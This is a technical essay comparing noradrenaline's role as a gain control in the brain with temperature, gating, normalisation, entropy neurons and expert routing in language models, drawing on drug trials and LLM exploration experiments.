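Suppose a model has only three tokens to choose from, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The rule that turns logits into probabilities, called softmax, makes each token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its logit. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

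| T | Logits divided by T | Top token | Middle token | Bottom token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The top token is 7.4 times as likely as the middle one at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. The top token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0, and all three probabilities approach one third as T grows without limit. The tokens keep the same order of probability at every temperature.

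The table also describes a reinforcement learner that expects 2, 1 and 0 coins from three slot machines, with β equal to 1/T. But the learner's values are estimates of future reward, while a language model's first stage of training sets its logits so that, at T = 1, the probabilities match how often each token comes next in real text.

Later training with rewards brings logits closer to values. One common method also penalises the model for drifting far from its starting version. The difference between the new and old logits is then proportional to the expected reward for choosing each token, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*.

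Reinforcement learning also gives a reason to vary β. According to *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2003), β should ideally start low, while the agent does not yet know which actions bring reward, and rise as it collects more reward. Engineers often raise β on a fixed schedule, but this does not work when the environment changes, because the agent then needs to explore again.

### Adaptive gain theory

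*An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function* (Aston-Jones and Cohen, 2005) proposes how the brain might solve this problem. The theory builds on recordings from monkeys, which *Neuroethology of reward and decision making* summarises. When a monkey was absorbed in a task, its locus coeruleus neurons had a moderate baseline rate and fired bursts linked to the task's cues and the monkey's responses. When it was distractible and made more errors, the neurons switched to a high baseline rate. When it was sleepy, they fired slowly and without bursts. *The emerging role of norepinephrine in cognitive dysfunctions of Parkinson's disease* gives rates of 8 to 10 impulses a second for the bursts and 2 to 5 for the baseline.

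Aston-Jones and Cohen proposed that both patterns work by changing gain. A burst follows a decision about something relevant to the task and briefly makes other neurons more responsive, which helps the animal act on that decision. A high baseline makes neurons more responsive to everything, all the time. Noise and irrelevant events then have more influence, so the animal is more likely to leave what it is doing and try something else. Two frontal regions that track rewards and downsides, the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex, send strong projections to the locus coeruleus. Aston-Jones and Cohen suggest that these regions select the firing pattern that serves the animal best over short and long periods. On their account, the bursts continue while the task remains rewarding, and the baseline rises when its rewards dwindle.

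This theory complicates the comparison with T. A rise in baseline noradrenaline from low to intermediate should make behaviour more focused, and a further rise to high should make it more random, so the equivalent T would first fall and then rise. Predicting the effect of extra noradrenaline from the theory therefore requires knowing the animal's starting level.

*Locus Coeruleus Norepinephrine in Learned Behavior* objects that adaptive gain theory does not explain which events in the environment make the locus coeruleus switch firing patterns, or whether bursts at different moments in a task have different roles. The theory's main rival is network reset theory, in which an event that calls for new behaviour triggers a burst in the locus coeruleus that interrupts ongoing activity across the brain. This idea resembles Yu and Dayan's unexpected uncertainty. In adaptive gain theory, bursts keep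 an animal on its current task, whereas in network reset theory they help it to abandon its current behaviour.

### Gain inside a network and at its last layer

The idea that noradrenaline changes gain is older than adaptive gain theory. In *A Network Model of Catecholamine Effects*, Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen (1990) modelled the effect of catecholamines, a chemical family that includes noradrenaline and dopamine, as a change in gain, or how strongly each unit responds to its inputs. Higher gain helped a network of units tell a signal from noise, although it did not help a single unit do so.

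Amplification does not help a single unit detect a signal, because it amplifies the noise in the input as well. Any cut-off an observer applies to the output is equivalent to a cut-off on the input, so the possible combinations of hits and false alarms stay the same.

When later units in a chain add noise of their own, a higher gain in an earlier unit can make a signal easier to detect. Suppose a unit responds with 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍˣ), where g is the gain, and its input x is 1 when a signal is present and −1 when it is absent. With g = 1, its outputs are 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. With g = 2, they are 0.88 and 0.12, a gap of 0.76. If the next unit adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, raising the gain from 1 to 2 increases the gap from 0.9 to 1.5 standard deviations of that noise.

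Changing the gain inside a network can change which option scores highest, but changing the sampling temperature never does. For example, suppose a network scores options A and B by adding up the responses of the units that support each one. Each unit responds to its input x with tanh(g·x), where g is the gain and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. One unit with an input of 2 supports option A, and two units with inputs of 0.5 each support option B.

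| Gain g | Score for A | Score for B | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | A |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.52 | B |

Doubling the gain barely affects the unit for A, which was already near its limit, but it raises the response of both units for B. With the original scores of 0.96 and 0.92, A remains the more likely choice at every temperature. If the units were linear, doubling the gain would double both scores, which would have the same effect as halving T. Changing the gain differs from changing the temperature because real neurons and the units inside a transformer are non-linear. The same property allowed a single factor to switch Tsuda and colleagues' recurrent networks between behaviours.

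In a transformer, dividing the logits by T has the same effect as dividing the last matrix by T. It is a change of gain, but at one place only, after all the layers have finished their work. (Some models also contain neurons that flatten the output distribution from within, a case of internal gain control.)

Temperature can affect the model's later computation only through the token the program draws. If a program runs the same prompt at T = 0.5 and at T = 2 and happens to draw the same token both times, the text, the key-value cache and the next logits are identical. In an animal, by contrast, a rise in noradrenaline would change the response to the next sound even if it had not changed the animal's previous movement.

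Of the six criteria, temperature does well on modulation because it scales the logits without adding content. It fails on breadth because it acts on a single vector, and on target-specific response because it has only one target. It persists through an answer only because the program reapplies it at every token.

Temperature can still have a large indirect influence. If each token has a 1% chance of sending an answer off course, an answer of 500 tokens has a 99% chance of going wrong at least once. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a high fixed temperature during reinforcement learning gives more varied answers but also more nonsense, while a low one narrows the range of answers too soon. The paper proposes exploring early in each answer, when the model is most uncertain about the next token, and exploiting later. An agent whose β rises over time also explores first and exploits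 later.

### Atomoxetine and propranolol in human volunteers

Random exploration means choosing less-valued options through noise, and directed exploration means choosing options because they are informative. If noradrenaline works like a temperature, drugs that change it should alter random but not directed exploration. Three placebo-controlled trials in healthy people provide evidence on this prediction.

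Warren, Wilson and colleagues tested 22 students in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (2017). Atomoxetine blocks the reabsorption of noradrenaline and so raises its level outside cells. Each student took 40 mg in one session and a placebo in another, a week apart, and about three hours later played 120 short games. In each game, two options gave between 1 and 100 points, varying around a fixed but unknown average. The computer dictated the first four choices to control how much the player knew about each option. The player then had one, six or eleven free choices. Exploring can improve later choices when several remain, but has no use when only one is left, so the researchers measured how much behaviour on the first free choice changed as the number of remaining choices grew.

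They fitted that choice with a two-option version of the softmax rule. Without a small term for preferring left or right, it is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + bonus)/σ))

where ΔR is the lead of option A in average points so far. The bonus is the extra value of A as a source of information, and is negative if the player knows more about A than about the other option. The decision noise σ stands exactly where T stands in a language model. With no bonus and a lead of 10 points, a player with σ = 5 picks the better option 88% of the time, and a player with σ = 10 picks it 73% of the time.

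Atomoxetine reduced random exploration, although Warren and colleagues had expected it to cause an increase. When players knew less about one option, noise on placebo rose from 5.2 with one free choice to 9.8 with six. On atomoxetine it rose only from 6.2 to 7.6, partly because it started higher. When players knew both options equally well, the result was less consistent. The rise was slightly larger on atomoxetine than on placebo with six free choices, but smaller with eleven. The drug had no detectable effect on directed exploration or on the points players earned.

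The researchers offer several explanations. Noradrenaline may reduce noise in decisions, as it seems to do in songbirds, which sing more variably after losing it. Or three hours of testing may have left the students tired and low on noradrenaline, and the drug may have raised it to the intermediate level at which adaptive gain theory predicts focused behaviour. Atomoxetine may also have strengthened bursts of firing more than baseline firing. The drug raises dopamine in the prefrontal cortex too, which makes all these explanations harder to confirm. An earlier trial of reboxetine, a similar drug, found no effect on exploration, but it compared separate groups of people and was less able to distinguish the two kinds of exploration.

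Because of the possible effect on dopamine, Dubois, Habicht and colleagues chose a more selective drug, propranolol, for *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (2021). Propranolol blocks one family of noradrenaline receptors, the β receptors (unrelated to the β of the softmax rule). The researchers split 60 people into three groups and gave each group 40 mg of propranolol, 400 mg of the dopamine blocker amisulpride, or a placebo. In each round, the participants chose which of three trees to pick apples from, after seeing a few sample apples from some of the trees.

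This study separated two kinds of randomness. Softmax noise depends on value, so an agent often picks a slightly worse option but hardly ever a terrible one. The standard model of value-free random exploration is the ε-greedy rule, in which an agent picks among all options with equal probability on a fraction ε of its choices. If three options are worth 2, 1 and −10, softmax at T = 1 picks the last one less than once in 200,000 choices, while an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks it once in 30.

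The game often included a tree with plainly small apples, which people had little reason to pick unless they were exploring without regard to value. People on propranolol picked it less often than those on placebo or amisulpride. They were also more consistent when given the same choice twice, and their fitted ε was lower. Amisulpride did not change ε, and neither drug changed how much people favoured trees they had never sampled. This is fairly good evidence that noradrenaline contributes to random choice, but ε is not a temperature. A language model with a similar setting would occasionally pick a token uniformly at random from its whole vocabulary, which would usually be gibberish in context.

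The same dose of propranolol gave a different result in *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* by Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022). Their 69 participants, 24 of them on propranolol, harvested virtual apple trees that yielded less each time, and decided when to leave for a fresh tree, which took 6 or 12 seconds to reach. Participants tended to stay after a good harvest, but those on propranolol did so slightly less than those on placebo. Cremer and colleagues interpret this as propranolol making decisions noisier.

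The evidence for this interpretation is weak. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.050), and the inverse temperature fitted to each person's choices was almost the same on propranolol as on placebo. The researchers point out that the range of harvests was narrow, so the fitted parameter may have been too insensitive to show a difference.

| Trial | Drug | Expected if noradrenaline makes choices more random | Result |
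|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Atomoxetine, 40 mg (raises noradrenaline) | More random exploration | Less |
| Dubois and colleagues | Propranolol, 40 mg (blocks β receptors) | Less random exploration | Less, of the value-free kind |
| Cremer and colleagues | Propranolol, 40 mg (blocks β receptors) | Less random exploration | Possibly more noise, no change in fitted temperature |

The claim that noradrenaline is the brain's temperature could mean that more noradrenaline corresponds to a higher T or to a lower one. Only the study by Dubois and colleagues fits the higher-T version. The other two fit the lower-T version, one of them barely. Animal experiments mostly support the higher-T version. Warren and colleagues describe work in which rodents played against computer opponents that predicted their moves. Increasing noradrenaline release in the anterior cingulate cortex made the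 rodents' choices more random, and suppressing it made them less random. According to Dubois and colleagues, lowering noradrenaline activity in monkeys made their choices more consistent.

Adaptive gain theory predicts a rise and fall that could reconcile all these results if the subjects started from different noradrenaline levels. But the human trials did not measure noradrenaline in the brain, and without a known starting level the theory could fit almost any outcome. The drugs also act differently, since atomoxetine leaves more noradrenaline available to every type of receptor, while propranolol blocks only one family. Noradrenaline probably affects how closely choices follow known values, but the trials do not support treating it as a single control that always shifts choices in the same direction.

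### Language models in exploration games

Researchers can change a language model's temperature precisely, without side effects, and observe how the model explores. Many of these experiments use bandit games, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave models two such games and compared them with people who had played the same ones. One game had two arms with fixed average payouts and lasted ten rounds. The other had four arms whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds. For each player, the researchers fitted a rule in which the chance of picking arm k is proportional to

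exp(β [Qₖ + φSₖ + ρ·repeatₖ])

Here Q is the player's estimate of the arm's payout, S is the uncertainty of that estimate, and "repeat" is 1 for the arm chosen last time and 0 for the others. A low β means more random exploration, a high φ means more directed exploration, and ρ measures the habit of repeating a choice.

Raising the sampling temperature from low to default to high, with the same prompts, did not systematically shift any of these parameters in the basic models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). In the two-armed game, having models write out their reasoning before choosing generally increased directed exploration and reduced random exploration. With a high reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini sought information more than people did. Reasoning helped less in the four-armed game. Most models earned more with it, but none matched people at directed exploration, and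 GPT-4o mini's exploration hardly improved.

Temperature probably did so little partly because the gap between logits was large. If a model's logit for one arm is 10 higher than for the other, it picks that arm more than 99.99% of the time at T = 1 and still 99.3% of the time at T = 2. Thinking can change the logits themselves, because the final choice then depends on text in which the model may have noted that it has hardly tried one of the arms.

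Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found such one-sided choices directly in other models. They asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model to look for gold on planet X or planet Y. Each condition had 200 games of 100 rounds, and the model had to answer with a single token. When both planets yielded gold a quarter of the time, people split their visits evenly, but at T = 0 the models made at least 80% of their visits to one planet in 90% to 97% of games. The models nearly always tried X first, and an early lucky find there was often enough to keep them on it.

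At T = 2 the rigid strategy mostly persisted. The clear exception was Gemini 2.5 in a version where one planet yielded a find 75% of the time and the other 25%. Its rate of choosing the better planet fell from 98% at T = 0 to 65% at T = 2, and its average number of finds dropped from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, which made up about 2% of the total. Those could account for only about two of the 24 lost finds, and much of the rest must come from visits to the worse planet. The extra randomness didn't help, because it sent the model away from a planet it had already identified as better.

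They also fitted an inverse temperature to the choices. It was close to 5, the highest value their method allowed, in nearly every condition, including most of those with T = 2. The exact figure means little because of this limit, but it illustrates that the temperature a psychologist would measure from a model's behaviour differs from the sampling temperature. The behavioural temperature depends on how strongly the model's logits respond to its record of wins and losses, and T only rescales those logits. The two bandit studies disagree about the models' baseline behaviour, since Zhang and colleagues found basic models more random than people and Wang and colleagues found models far more rigid. Differences in the games, prompts and models could explain this.

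Temperature had a more visible effect in a larger game. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama models on Little Alchemy 2, in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to create new ones. The full game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (1.3%) produce anything. The models played for 500 turns at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.

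At higher temperatures the models repeated themselves less and tried more new combinations, but most of these failed, and the number of discoveries rose only moderately. Temperature did not change the models' use of empowerment, the strategy of choosing elements that open up many further combinations. In this game "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so a player who understands the words has a large advantage.

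Pan and colleagues found that models favoured little-used elements more at higher temperatures, which they count as uncertainty-driven exploration. Noise alone could produce some of this effect, because a model that stops repeating its usual pairs will reach little-used elements by chance. GPT-4o discovered 35 elements on average, compared with 42 for people. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers and ran at a fixed temperature of 1, discovered 177. Temperature cannot explain a lead this large, because the other models also ran at 1 and gained only moderately from it. Reasoning may not be the whole explanation either, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in other ways too.

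Two other studies from 2026 found similar results outside bandit games. In *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026) asked three models to list animals at eight temperatures between 0 and 1, and compared the lists with those of 82 people. People made larger and less predictable jumps in meaning from one animal to the next and covered a wider range. Some temperatures matched people on one measure, but none matched them on all three, and raising the temperature did not steadily make the models more like people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that most of its findings were the same at a temperature of 0 as at 1.

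Yang and colleagues give a general reason for such results. Temperature varies individual tokens, so a model can produce many differently worded solutions that all follow the same plan. Most of the models tested in the games were released in 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may explore better, but this limit would still apply to them.

### Who sets the temperature, and on what information

A developer normally chooses T when sending a request or accepts a default, though some recent interfaces no longer offer the choice. The program then uses the same value for every token. The developer may know to use a low temperature for code and a higher one for fiction, but a fixed T does not respond to anything that happens during the answer, such as a failed attempt or growing uncertainty. The locus coeruleus, by contrast, receives input from frontal regions that may carry information about the animal's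 situation and its recent rewards. Ordinary sampling temperature therefore fails the criteria of self-control and a tie to needs or values.

An artificial agent can set its own temperature, however. The algorithm in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* makes small random changes to β, the learning rate and the discount factor, and moves each in the direction that brings more reward. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. During reinforcement learning, a second policy chooses the temperature based on the model's internal state, and the same task reward trains both this policy and the model. The temperature can vary between prompts and between positions in an answer. Models trained this way reasoned better and trained more stably than models trained with a fixed or scheduled temperature.

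A learned temperature of this kind meets the self-control criterion if the system includes the second policy. It also has some tie to values, because it was trained with reward. It fails on breadth because the signal depends on the model's internal state but changes only the final logits. To resemble noradrenaline more closely, the same signal would have to change gain in the layers that compute those logits.

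## Gating, normalisation and expert routing as gain control

Many operations inside a transformer's layers change the gain on a signal partway through the computation, as noradrenaline does in the cortex. They are therefore better candidates for a shared mechanism than sampling temperature, which acts only after the layers have run.

### Gain and divisive normalisation in the cortex

Gain modulation changes how strongly a neuron responds without changing which stimuli it prefers. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, gives the example of a visual neuron that always prefers lines of one orientation but responds to them more or less strongly depending on attention, arousal or movement. Acetylcholine, noradrenaline and background activity in the surrounding circuit can all cause such changes.

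One way in which a circuit adjusts gain by itself is divisive normalisation. Each neuron's response is its input divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours plus a constant, as *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity* defines it. In a simple form, where the pool includes the neuron itself,

response = x / (σ + sum of all inputs in the pool)

Suppose σ is 5 and a neuron with an input of 10 is active alone. Its response is 10/15, or 0.67. If neighbours with a total input of 30 become active, the response drops to 10/45, or 0.22, although the neuron's own input hasn't changed. Researchers first proposed the rule to explain responses in the visual cortex of cats, according to *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex*. Matteo Carandini and David Heeger later called it a canonical computation, meaning one that the brain repeats in many areas.

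Inhibitory neurons in the same local circuit can carry out divisive normalisation without a broadcast signal, as *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* shows in a model. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted a model to recordings from monkeys and found that neighbouring neurons contribute unequally to normalisation, depending on the orientations to which they respond. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that the scale and timing of normalisation differ between cortical layers, even within one visual area.

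### Gates in the feed-forward and attention layers

A gate is a computed number by which a network multiplies a signal. Many current language models use a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU, in which two matrices expand the residual vector x side by side. One produces values and the other produces gates:

output = W_down [ (W_up x) ⊙ swish(W_gate x) ]

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to 0 when z is large and negative. A value of 2 becomes 5.7 if the input to its gate is 3, and −0.3 if that input is −3. The gate can therefore amplify a value in one context and nearly remove it in another, which makes the layer more expressive.

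Attention layers can have gates too. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants in models of 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. The best one multiplied the output Y of each attention head by a gate computed from the normalised residual stream X at the current token:

Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(X W)

The sigmoid function keeps every gate between 0 and 1. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the gate lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.03 to 5.76. A learned gate that ignored the input lowered it only to 5.92, so more than half of the benefit came from adjusting the gate to each token.

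The gate solves a problem that arises because a head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. In that case, models without gates tend to put the weight on the first token of the text, whose value vector adds little to the output. On average, the first token received 46.7% of the attention without gates and 4.8% with them. The gates were mostly close to shut, with an average value of 0.12, because much of what the heads retrieve at any given token is not useful.

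### A worked example of RMS normalisation

RMS (root mean square) normalisation is the "norm" step before each attention and feed-forward layer in many current models. For a vector x with d entries,

RMS(x) = √( (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d )

norm(x) = w ⊙ x / RMS(x)

Here w is a set of learned weights, one per entry, that stay fixed after training. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries. Engineers introduced both to stabilise training.

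The vector (3, 4, 0, 0) has a mean square of 25/4 = 6.25, so its RMS is 2.5. With all the weights w set to 1, it normalises to (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). If some part of the network then writes 12 into the third slot, the mean square becomes 169/4 = 42.25, the RMS rises to 6.5 and the normalised vector becomes (0.46, 0.62, 1.85, 0). The 3 and the 4 are unchanged, but the gain on them has dropped by a factor of 6.5/2.5, or 2.6.

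Suppose this is the last normalisation in the model and the output layer gives the third slot zero weight. Every logit is then 2.6 times smaller, which has the same effect as sampling at T = 2.6. If token A's logit is five times the first slot and token B's is five times the second, the logits change from 6 and 8 to 2.3 and 3.1. The probability of B falls from 88% to 68%, but B remains more likely than A.

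In RMS normalisation, as in divisive normalisation, a large entry weakens the response to all the others. But RMS normalisation pools every entry equally. The constant in its denominator is also negligible, so it discards the overall size of its input and gives the same result for (3, 4, 0, 0) as for (30, 40, 0, 0). In the cortical formula, the constant σ makes the response to a weak input weaker than the response to a strong one.

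Large models do use big entries in this way. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a few fixed entries of the residual stream are far larger than the rest for nearly every token. In one of their models, the normalisation weight for such an entry was as low as 0.004, while most others were close to 1. The entry therefore increases the divisor for all the others but contributes almost nothing itself. When the researchers capped the stream's values at 100 in a model without attention gates, training broke down. Because these entries are large whatever the text, they are closer to a constant than to a signal.

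### Entropy neurons

Some models adjust their own temperature by writing to directions that the output layer almost ignores. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a small group of units in the last feed-forward layer called entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. These neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly affect any particular logit directly. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and the entropy neurons write nearly all their output to about a dozen directions that the output matrix almost ignores.

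To check that entropy neurons work through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error). They then repeated the test with the divisor of the final normalisation held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in other model families, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2.

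The activity of these neurons depends on what the model has read, so the internal temperature they set changes at every token, unlike the T a developer chooses. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100-token passage twice in a row. During the repeat, the model can predict each token confidently by copying. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average level in the first occurrence, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too confident. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition reduced the neuron's activity. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

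Later work shows that a model can work without this mechanism. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the divisor in each normalisation with a constant. This left the entropy neurons inactive, yet GPT-2 Medium's loss on one set of test texts rose by only about 0.1. The largest model, GPT-2 XL, became wildly overconfident on a very small number of unusual texts. This is consistent with removing a mechanism that limits confidence, but removing every normalisation also changes much else.

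Entropy neurons may also do more than set a temperature. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined cases where a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, disabling entropy neurons shifted whether the models relied on the prompt or on their training, and the paper concludes that these neurons inhibit copying from the prompt. Changing the temperature alone can't alter which answer ranks highest, so the neurons' small direct effects on the logits may matter when two answers are close.

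Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why models become more or less confident after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after, with very similar weights. It compared only weights, so these neurons could still be more or less active in the assistant.

### Why scaling the residual stream is not like arousal

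Arousal raises or lowers gain across much of the cortex. Multiplying a transformer's whole residual stream by a constant would not imitate this, because every normalisation divides the constant out. In the usual layout, for which *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) gives the equations, this includes a final normalisation just before the output matrix.

Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 0, 5, 0). The sum is (3, 4, 5, 0), which the following normalisation turns into (0.85, 1.13, 1.41, 0). Multiplying the stream by 10 before that layer does not change the layer's input, because the layer normalises the stream before reading it, so it again adds (0, 0, 5, 0). The sum is now (30, 40, 5, 0), which becomes (1.19, 1.59, 0.20, 0). The layer's contribution, previously the largest entry, is now much smaller than the other two nonzero entries. Scaling up the stream therefore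 makes the model rely more on what earlier layers have written and less on what later layers add, without making any layer more responsive.

The stream also grows without outside intervention. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, found that its average length in Phi-2, a 32-layer model, increased fivefold between layers 2 and 28. Normalisation removed this growth, so the feed-forward units received input of roughly the same size in late layers as in early ones.

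A change more like arousal would have to come after each normalisation. Doubling the output of every normalisation in the basic design would double both queries and keys, so each match score between them would quadruple and attention would become much more concentrated. The feed-forward units would respond differently because they are non-linear, and the logits would double even if the final vector kept its direction. The weights w already scale the output of each normalisation, but in an ordinary trained model they are constants.

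### Expert routing and load-balancing biases

In a mixture-of-experts model, each of many feed-forward layers is split into separate networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets a model have more parameters without doing more computation for each token. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, write the layer as

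h = u + Σᵢ gᵢ FFNᵢ(u)

where u is the input at one token and FFNᵢ is expert i. The router computes a score sᵢ for each expert by comparing u with a learned vector for that expert. The gate gᵢ equals sᵢ for the K experts with the highest scores and 0 for all the others. The larger models in the gated attention study had 128 experts and used eight for each token, so the router set the gain of the other 120 to zero.

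Without a balancing mechanism, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that the rarely used experts then learn too little and the overused ones become bottlenecks. Experts often run on separate processors, so uneven routing also leaves some expensive hardware idle, as *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but this conflicts with the aim of predicting text well.

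Wang and colleagues instead gave each expert a bias bᵢ, which the router adds to its score when it selects the top K. After each batch of training text, the training program counts how many tokens went to each expert and applies the rule

bᵢ ← bᵢ + 0.001 × sign(average load − load of expert i)

Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.60 for some token and an underloaded one scores 0.59. The gap between their biased scores shrinks by 0.002 with each batch, so after six batches the token goes to the underloaded expert. The bias affects only which expert is selected, and the gate gᵢ still equals the original score.

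In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more than an equal share of tokens with the usual penalty, and 4% more with the biases. Perplexity also fell slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, uses the method, according to *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025).

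These biases are the most persistent of the mechanisms considered here, since they change slowly over many batches. They also have a set point, or target value, which is an equal load for every expert. Their closest biological parallel, however, is homeostatic plasticity, by which neurons keep their own activity within a workable range. Leon gave the units of a small network a nearly identical rule, also modelled on homeostasis. The rule slightly raised a unit's threshold if the unit was active on more than 12% of examples and lowered it if the unit was active less often. Of the biologically inspired mechanisms Leon tested, this one helped most on two small classification tasks, while gain modulation had a smaller or less consistent effect.

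Each expert's bias depends only on that expert's load relative to the average, so the biases are separate corrections rather than one broadcast signal. They regulate load, which matters for efficient training but has little to do with the model's task. The rule updates the biases only during training, so they stay constant when people use the model.

### The Neuromodulation Gated Transformer

Knowles, Bensemann and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromodulation Gated Transformer*, set out to add neuromodulation to a transformer deliberately. They started from the large version of BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once and does not generate one. After layer 21 they inserted a gating block, GB, made of three further transformer layers with a sigmoid function at the end. The block reads the activations x of the layer before it and produces a gate for every one of them:

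x_gate = GB(x) ⊙ x

They compared this model with unchanged BERT and with a version in which the same three extra layers passed their output straight on without gating. The ungated version is a good control because it separates the effect of gating from that of extra parameters. They trained each model three times on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding.

| Model | Average score | Average without ReCoRD |
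|---|---|---|
| Unchanged BERT | 68.27 | 70.1 |
| Extra layers with gating | 68.64 | 70.6 |
| Extra layers without gating | 66.06 | 70.3 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and unchanged BERT had the best score on half of the tasks. Most of the gap between the two models with extra layers comes from one reading task, ReCoRD, on which scores varied widely between runs of the same model. Without that task, little of the gap remains (last column). Knowles and colleagues suggest that the new layers, which started from random values, needed more training before the comparison.

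The results therefore provide little evidence about whether neuromodulation would help a transformer, and the design is not much like neuromodulation. The gating block computes a separate gate for every activation at every token instead of broadcasting one signal, and it keeps no state between inputs. It would presumably count as a "tensor decoration" under Li and colleagues' strict definition.

### Breadth and persistence

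These mechanisms all change how strongly a signal counts, so they match neuromodulation reasonably well on modulation, but much less well on breadth and persistence.

| Mechanism | What one signal reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward gate | One hidden unit | One token |
| Attention gate | One head, or one entry of its output | One token |
| RMS normalisation | The whole vector, at one point in the network | One token |
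| Entropy neuron | All the logits, but no earlier layer | One token |
| Expert routing | One expert in one layer | One token |
| Load-balancing bias | One expert in one layer | Many training batches, then fixed |

Broader gates have so far worked less well. In the Qiu, Wang and colleagues study, perplexity was 5.80 when the heads in a layer shared the same gate values, compared with 5.76 when each head had its own, and the first token still received 30% of the attention. Qiu, Huang and colleagues placed a gate after each normalisation. A separate gate for each entry in the vector improved the model, while a single gate for the whole vector made little difference. Both studies judged gates by how well a model predicts text and answers test questions. Neither tested whether a broad signal helps a system switch between lasting states, as serotonin does in the roundworm.

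The best candidate for a broad signal inside a transformer is a stable direction in the residual stream that nobody designed. Feed-forward units in a trained model are mostly off. In Phi-2, the median unit was active at 7.6% of positions, compared with 48% in an untrained copy. Tuomi traced this to the average of the normalised residual stream over ordinary text, which points in this stable direction. Nearly every unit in the middle layers has weights that oppose the direction, which inhibits the unit far more than its own bias does. When Tuomi removed the stream's component along the direction at layer 10, strong activations became about nine times as common. Doubling the component made them rarer, and an equally large change in a random direction had almost no effect. Six of the eight other models Tuomi examined show the same pattern, and the two exceptions belong to one family.

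A single number, the size of that component, thus affects how readily thousands of units respond. It shifts their thresholds rather than multiplying their responses, but it affects many more units than an ordinary gate does. On normal text it barely changes, so it works more like a fixed setting than a signal. But it collapsed when Tuomi fed the model one token repeatedly, and the share of active units at layer 24 rose from 9% to 79%. When normal text followed, activity returned most of the way to its usual level within two or three tokens.

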